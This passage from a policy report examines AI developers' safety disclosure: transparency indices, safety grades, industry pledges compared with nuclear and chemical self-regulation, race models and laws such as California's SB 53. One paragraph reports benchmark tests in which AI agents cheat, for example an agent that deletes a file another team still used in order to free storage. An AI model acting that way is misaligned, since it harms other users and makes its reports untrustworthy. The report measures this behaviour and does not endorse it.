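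Reported releases of the chemicals tracked throughout the period fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. It is unclear how much of this fall was real, because factories report their own numbers. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the large reductions companies reported did not always show up in the air. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also looked unlike that of genuine measurements. Factories don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set amount of it, and Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts might come from factories dropping below that threshold. Other pollution laws were tightening in the same years, so not all of the real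 decline can be credited to the inventory.

Lenders can put similar pressure on governments. After Mexico's financial crisis of 1994–95, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) created a data standard whose subscribers promise to publish specified economic statistics on a fixed timetable. *Sovereign Borrowing Cost and the IMF's Data Standards Initiatives* (2006), by John Cady and Anthony Pellechio of the IMF, examined new bonds from emerging economies. It found that subscribers paid a spread, the extra interest that lenders charge for risk, about a fifth lower than other governments in similar economic conditions. *Does Transparency Pay?* (2008), by Rachel Glennerster and Yongseok Shin, compared spreads before and after countries adopted the standard or let the IMF publish its reports on them. Spreads fell by 11 per cent on average, which would take 0.44 points off a spread of four percentage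 points. The fall was larger where the government had been more secretive.

Governments that publish more of their economic data are often making other reforms too, so part of the saving may come from those reforms. Glennerster and Shin reduced this problem by using the IMF's calendar, which governments do not control, to date the release of information. The standard covers what a government publishes and when, but not whether the numbers are right. Argentina subscribed in 1996, and in 2013 the IMF censured it for inaccurate inflation and growth figures. The case is a limited model for reducing secrecy about AI, because a government needs lenders to trust its accounts, but its borrowing does not depend on its military software.

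Restaurants and factories also had no choice about taking part. AI companies can decline to answer the people who rank them, and most have.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators for a company's leading model, and the company earns a point for each indicator on which it has publicly disclosed enough. In 2025, 34 indicators covered what goes into a model (such as data and compute), 30 covered the model itself and 36 covered its use. One indicator is for disclosing how much compute the final training run took, and another is for publishing a policy to protect whistleblowers. Two researchers mark every answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 marks and settled the others by discussion. Companies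 could then respond to their draft scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average | Highest | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 | 54 | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 40.7 | 95 | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged |

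Part of the rise in 2024 came from the new way of collecting answers. In the first edition, the researchers could miss information that was already public, but in the second, each company had a strong incentive to point it out. Companies also released new information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators per company, worth 14.2 points on average.

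The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because a company could have lost points without changing its practices. The researchers changed the questions and made many of them stricter. For example, companies had to list the capabilities they had specifically trained a model for, whereas in 2024 any clear description of several things it could do earned a point. The share of approached companies that agreed to write a report also fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Reports that companies write themselves score about twice as high as those the researchers compile, partly because only the company can add unpublished facts.

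Some of the decline is real, however. Wan and colleagues list questions that a company answered in 2024 but left blank a year later. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, and AI21 Labs put its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens. Meta had described which behaviours it prohibited in Llama 2, but published nothing similar for Llama 4.

Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. The other two gained points: IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-to-last in 2025. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

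### Grades for safety and tests of behaviour

Other rankings judge more than openness. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and answers to a questionnaire. Each expert decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't trace how a company got its grade the way they can with the Stanford index.

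| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | D− |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | D− |

Every company except Meta scored higher on information sharing than overall. Companies evidently find it easier to describe their precautions than to convince the panel that they are adequate, and no company got more than a D+ for planning against catastrophic loss of control. Combining disclosure and the adequacy of precautions in one grade can discourage openness, because a company that publishes an alarming test result may gain a little for candour and lose more for the result.

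A tester can also measure the models directly, without involving the company. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave on 17 sets of safety tests. One set measures how often AI agents cheat, using 25 scenarios and running each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal reports that an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent. The gap between Google's two models is a reason to score individual models as well as the companies that make them.

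A developer's silence matters much less for behaviour that anyone with access can test. It still hides models that the developer uses only internally, and facts about training that can't be learned by questioning a model. Gray Swan doesn't publish its test questions, to keep them out of training data, so readers have to trust Gray Swan instead of the developer.

### What companies, customers and investors did about the scores

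The index's clearest effects are on documentation. During the 2024 round, AI21 Labs published its first model card (a document describing a model and its limits) for its Jurassic-2 model, and Stability AI substantially revised one of its model cards. Some companies set up internal procedures for answering the index. In 2025, eight of the thirteen companies disclosed how they guard their models' weights against theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. That year Wan and colleagues also supplied sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the samples' format. This suggests that the index influences how a company describes its practices more than it influences the practices themselves.

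A comparison between companies that have already been ranked and companies new to the ranking would be stronger evidence. Bommasani and colleagues cite an example from face recognition, where an audit found that three companies' systems were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested those three again, along with two companies that the first audit had left out. The original three had narrowed the gap considerably, while the two newcomers had gaps as large as the others had started with. The Stanford index shows no such contrast, since in 2024 the eight companies it had scored before averaged only one point more than the six newcomers. This is a weak test because all fourteen had just filled in the same questionnaire, but it gives little support to the idea that the first ranking had changed behaviour by itself.

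It is also hard to tell whether the safety grades changed what companies did. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks in that period, as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law may explain the change better than the grade does. The Future of Life Institute also reports that the four highest-ranked companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and a low mark for keeping pledges did not stop them.

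Customers influence which companies score well. The top three in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Such companies scored about five times as high as the rest on data, compute and other inputs. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its legal risk, so it has a reason to ask where the data came from, and IBM addresses that question in its advertising. But these three companies also have less of a technical lead to protect than OpenAI or Google. Amazon, which sells to businesses but also competes with the largest developers, scored 39. The five big companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

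In its answers, Google declined to disclose how much compute it had used, arguing that the figure, combined with other details, could give competitors an idea of its methods. A better rank would have to bring large benefits to outweigh that risk.

Buyers may also find a company-wide grade of limited use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business readers, cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in production. Gray Swan's results are closer to what buyers need, but they are only days old, so it is too early to know whether anyone has switched supplier because of them.

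Nobody appears to have measured how AI companies' share prices move when a score comes out, as Hamilton did for pollution. This would be difficult because none of the start-ups in the 2025 index had publicly traded shares at the time, and at Google or Amazon the effect of one model's ranking would be hard to separate from everything else that moves the price. Investors can learn more from the facts that a company must reveal when it sells shares to the public. There is also no evidence that a lender has charged an AI company more because of a poor grade.

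The pressure may come mostly from people who are neither customers nor investors. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford describe Lauren Kogen's 2022 study of a ranking of 26 technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the organisers' internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly been influential, in part as a resource for social movements. Bommasani and colleagues hope for something similar from journalists, officials and employees who already want their company to be more open.

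Those audiences can use only what is public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly send information to recipients privately. A developer that told a regulator more and the public less would fall in the Stanford index, even if the people best placed to act on the information were better informed as a result.

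## Joint pledges and self-regulation by companies

In a joint pledge, several companies accept the same limit, each because the others do, whereas rankings leave each company to decide alone how open or careful to be. Pledges therefore mainly affect L, what a company gets back for its own restraint.

### Why a company might want a limit on itself

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes safety as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Companies could go on cutting safety to keep up with each other until winning is barely worth the risk.

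*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Above a certain number, the firms in the model keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

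A firm in that position can gain from being bound by a rule if its rivals are bound too. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that this is another possible explanation for companies' public calls for regulation, since shared limits relieve the pressure to cut safety. The model shows that a company could have this motive, but doesn't establish that any particular company does.

Firms still need an agreement when safety research improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can move. To avoid a race, each firm must come to expect the other to hold back.

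### A model of pledges with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied when a promise makes that expectation reasonable in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, two developers race for a prize over many rounds. Each can work safely, which costs money and sets its speed at 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and gives it a higher speed, s. The faster developer takes the prize, and they split it if their speeds are equal. A developer that worked unsafely loses everything with probability p.

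Safe work is better for the pair when p is above 1 − 1/s. But developers who copy whoever is doing well settle on safe work only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, both developers would be better off safe, but competition pushes them the other way. With p at 60 per cent and the paper's other values, the average payoffs per round are:

| A developer's payoff | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
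|---|---|---|
| Works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Works unsafely | 61 | 31 |

Unsafe work pays more whatever the rival does, so without a pledge both end up with 31 instead of 51.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to work safely. The promise holds only if both agree, and a developer that refuses can take risks without penalty. In the lower part of the dangerous range, the most successful strategy is to sign, work safely with another signatory, work unsafely with anyone who refuses, and punish a signatory that cheats. Two developers who follow this strategy get 51 each, minus anything deducted for making the pledge. A developer that refuses gets 31 against one that follows it, so refusing brings no advantage.

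Cheating would still earn a payoff of 61 if it went unpunished. The penalty in the model cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than an honest developer's. Punishing also slows the punisher. The arrangement works well if the punisher's speed falls by 0.3, but if it falls by 1, the punisher stops completely and some cheats survive. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, with similar results, though a weaker penalty does less to prevent unsafe work.

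A real pledge would therefore need a promise precise enough for everyone to agree when someone has broken it, a way to detect the breach, and a penalty that hurts the cheat more than the punisher. In the model, breaches are visible because each developer can see how the other worked in earlier rounds. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues therefore regard unsafe work as desirable when p is below 33 per cent, and consider it an advantage of voluntary pledges that they do not restrict such work. This argument fails if people outside the race would bear much of the harm.

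### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American companies that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his history of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because the companies believed that another bad accident at any plant could close them all.

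INPO sends teams, which include staff from other operators, to inspect each plant against written standards and grade it from 1 to 5. Rees describes how INPO's president showed the grades, company by company, to chief executives at their annual meeting. The operators' mutual insurer also required INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums.

INPO's peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was much more effective after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close plants, had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning letter about the company's management, and within months the company's two top executives had left.

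The industry's record improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year in the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. These gains cannot all be attributed to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its rules over the same period. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), linked some of the later gain in output to the sale of plants into competitive markets and to mergers between owners.

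Inspections by INPO and the NRC also missed growing damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not publish the grades it gives nuclear plants. Campaigners sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to obtain INPO reports it held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. Confidentiality makes it easier for operators to admit mistakes to each other, but the public cannot check whether the system works. Operators in the 1980s also had little to lose by teaching each other, since most were regional monopolies. AI developers compete for customers, so they would have more to lose by being as candid with each other.

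### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other subjects. At first, they reported their own progress without outside checks, and in practice the association did not expel companies that fell short.

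Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow several thousand plants from 1987 to 1996, adjusting emissions for toxicity, plant size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

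A weak pledge can attract companies that need a better reputation without making them earn it. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), in which Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade programmes, supports this explanation. Unlike Responsible Care, a forestry programme that expelled companies for breaking its rules did not attract the worst polluters.

Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically similar plants owned by non-members between 1988 and 2001. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent. The results may differ because an explosion damages the company's own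 plant and is hard to hide, while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours.

The pollution figures again come from factories' own reports, so members would look worse than they were if they reported more honestly than other companies. The association evidently thought self-reporting was not enough, because from 2005 it required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

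### What AI companies promised, and what they did

AI companies' pledges have mostly resembled early Responsible Care more than INPO.

| Pledge | Companies | Central promises |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Test models, share information about risks, protect weights, report publicly on capabilities and limits |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk limits, and do not develop or deploy a model that would exceed them |
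| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 | Keep a safety team, test models, protect data and be more transparent |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 | Set up internal controls, an internal check on them, outside audits and oversight by the board |

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original text. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

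Companies scored lowest on protecting the weights of unreleased models, averaging 17 per cent. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, and the other eleven companies scored zero. The promise made little sense for some of those eleven, because they mostly build products on other companies' models. A zero also does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and a company may have a good reason not to describe its defences against theft.

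The score therefore measures something between compliance and disclosure. It also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, since nobody had scored the same companies beforehand. Wang and colleagues blame the pledge's design, which included no way to monitor the companies, and suggest that signatories should publish a report on each promise after six months. The July 2023 version was also loosely worded. It covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have signed without taking on any obligations. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best.

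The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required signatories to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies by the following month. The list did not include the other eight signatories, among them Mistral, IBM, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai). xAI had published only a draft, which covered models it was not yet developing, and it missed its May target for a final version.

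People can still disagree about what counts as a breach of a published framework. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise of transparency. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The text of the commitments supported either interpretation, and no one was responsible for deciding between them.

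Companies have found it harder to keep promises to hold back dangerous models than promises to publish documents. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Billy Perrigo reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense for one company to make such promises while competitors pressed ahead. Both companies had in effect made their restraint depend on what their rivals did, much like the successful strategy in Han's model, but they had no reliable way to observe those rivals. California and the European Union have since made parts of the Seoul promise legally binding.

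### Chinese pledges and the Frontier Model Forum

Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments. More important companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate Chinese pledge in December 2024. Scott Singer pointed out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that this pledge had much in common with the Seoul commitments. The main thing missing from the Chinese pledge was a commitment to publish the level of risk at which a company would stop.

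The alliance that organised the pledge has close ties to China's industry ministry. That could give it more leverage over its members than a purely private association would have, but foreign rivals cannot tell whether anyone uses that leverage. The low grades that DeepSeek and Alibaba still receive for information sharing suggest that the pledge has so far done little to keep outsiders informed.

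Rivals can also promise to share information with each other that they withhold from the public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such an exchange raises L for its participants and limits R.

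The Forum's six members took the top six places in the White House scoring, each with at least 60 per cent. This is weak evidence that membership makes a company more careful. The members are also among the richest developers, and membership itself helps satisfy two of the 30 indicators: whether a company belongs to a forum for sharing information, and whether that forum deals with risks. The Forum does not publish a record of who shared what. INPO is also secretive, but it sends inspectors, while the Forum depends on what its members volunteer.

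### Promises to slow down if others do

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it did not ask any company to do so. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman of Thinking Machines commented that a statement alone might be useful because it creates common knowledge that coordination may be needed, so each company knows that the others know it too.

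In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access like that of employees, whatever its rivals did. Limiting the rate of progress, however, would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments. Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to release better products more slowly can look like a cartel.

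Other chief executives responded warmly but promised less. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. Neither said how much his company would slow down, when, or under what conditions, so nobody could check later whether they had followed through.

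In the White House accord that followed on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to the four layers of control and to meet regularly to set safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new legal requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

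Outside audits improve on the 2023 commitments, but their value depends on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in this, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies a model of the race to the accord, attributes racing to three causes: firms value early profits more than later ones, each ignores part of the danger it imposes on others, and all are competing for a prize. Better controls may make the race less dangerous, but they do not remove that competition.

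On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements, including a limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve its successors. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too.

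Anthropic had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If it happened as described, the delay was a real sacrifice. But it became public only after it had begun, and rivals cannot know when Anthropic would otherwise have started the run.

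Amodei relies on recruitment as well as formal agreements. Anthropic asks job candidates who turn down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices influenced the choice, and Amodei says the companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other company. His more basic objection is that Anthropic's way of leading on safety includes racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to race, and that its standards are still far too low.

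### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve their own interests, often by keeping competitors out. Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that held every company to the same pace would preserve Anthropic's lead.

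Parts of the plan count against that charge. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. A company seeking a shield would ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic's waiting period also applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule for everyone would most restrict whichever company was ahead. On the other hand, a large company can afford embedded evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new one can.

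Outsiders may be unable to determine supporters' motives, because the same rule can serve both purposes. In the Chicago model, fewer competitors make the race safer, so a law that kept new companies out could both lower the risk of catastrophe and raise existing companies' profits. The details of a proposal are better evidence than its supporters' motives: who writes the standard, who can inspect, and whether the penalty would hurt the company that asked for it. Karpf's objection is strongest when companies do all of this themselves, as they do under the White House accord.

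## Laws that require disclosure

Until 1964, an American company could avoid many federal disclosure rules if its shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on a stock exchange. Companies listed on an exchange had to register with the government, file regular accounts, send shareholders detailed statements before votes, and report their insiders' share dealings. Congress then extended all four duties to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders (later 500). Because the change affected only some companies, economists could treat it as a natural experiment.

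Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) followed 240 companies that had been exempt from all four duties and were now large enough to fall under them. Between January 1963 and November 1965, as the law was proposed, passed and took effect, these companies' shares gained between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent more than those of exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation. The study also covered the ten weeks around the news that a company had begun to comply. Shares gained about 3.5 per cent more than expected in those weeks, and nothing unusual happened in the weeks just before or after. A general rise in the market could not explain this gain, because the dates depended on each company's financial year.

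Greenstone and colleagues favour one explanation for why the law raised share prices even though any of the companies could have published accounts voluntarily. Investors had paid less for the shares because they expected managers to waste some of the money. Managers could not bind themselves to avoid waste, but a legal penalty made it less likely. Part of the shareholders' gain may have come at the managers' expense, so the higher prices do not prove that society was better off.

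For AI, the experiment suggests that compulsory disclosure can be worth more than it costs, even where companies had not volunteered it. It is weaker evidence about secrecy between rivals, because a competitor can learn little about how to make a product from a balance sheet but may learn a good deal from a report on how a model was trained. The evidence is also limited because share prices measure gains to investors, while a safety disclosure mostly protects people who own no shares.

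### How a legal duty changes the choice

When every developer has to publish, an open company no longer loses ground to silent rivals, so it can be more willing to support a law than to publish alone. In August 2026, OpenAI said that California should amend its AI safety law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). But once a law exists, equal treatment does little to make a company obey it. The company will see its rivals' reports whether or not it publishes its own, so L, the value of what it learns in return, gives it no reason to comply. Compliance depends mainly on P, the expected penalty for hiding.

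A duty to report also makes silence easier to interpret, because a missing report is a breach whether the company had bad results or ran no tests. A ban on false statements raises B, the benefit of being believed, because readers know that lying is risky for the company. It also brings real companies a little closer to the theory of unravelling, which assumes that firms cannot lie.

In the invented example at the start of this report, the developer would publish only if P came to more than $30 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so P for a single violation could not exceed $1 million even if discovery were certain. A developer that considered only the fine would stay silent. The law therefore has to rely heavily on damage to reputation and on companies' reluctance to be seen breaking the law.

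### What California's SB 53 requires

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, and it took effect in January 2026. An analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry.

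The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply to large developers.

| What the developer must provide | Which developers | Who receives it | Deadline |
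|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | Public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days, with a justification |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All | Public | By the model's release |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large | Public | By the model's release |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large | State emergency office, confidentially | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
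| Report of a critical safety incident | All | State emergency office, confidentially | 15 days after discovery |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

Release means making a model available to others, so a model that a developer uses only internally needs no public report. The public can read in the framework how the company says it manages such models, but only the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the risk assessments. This is close to the confidential channel in Ding's model and should limit pursuit by rivals, but rivals who wanted to slow down together could not use the assessments to check on each other.

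SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of its weights and the use of outside evaluators. The company chooses what to promise on each, but it violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

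Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine, which applies only to large developers. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story, reports that New York and Illinois used SB 53 as a blueprint. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement. Its law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also uses safety frameworks and incident reports.

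The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold, so it covers smaller developers than California's SB 53 does. It applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025 developers have had to prepare technical documentation, instructions for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). SB 53 has no comparable requirement for training data, one of the subjects on which Wan and colleagues found companies most opaque. The strictest European duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

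A Code of Practice describes one way of meeting these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories commit to reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and some other harms within fifteen. Under the safety chapter, they send most details to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where this is needed to reduce risk. European law may therefore leave a regulator better informed than California's does, but give the public less information about safety.

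The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

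### What the laws have produced so far

Companies have published the documents. Anthropic, for example, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. In it, the company promises to list and justify its changes within 30 days of any material update. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that this promise follows the statute almost word for word. Anthropic published four versions by July 2026 but withdrew the first three, so readers can see the changes it reports but cannot check them against the earlier texts.

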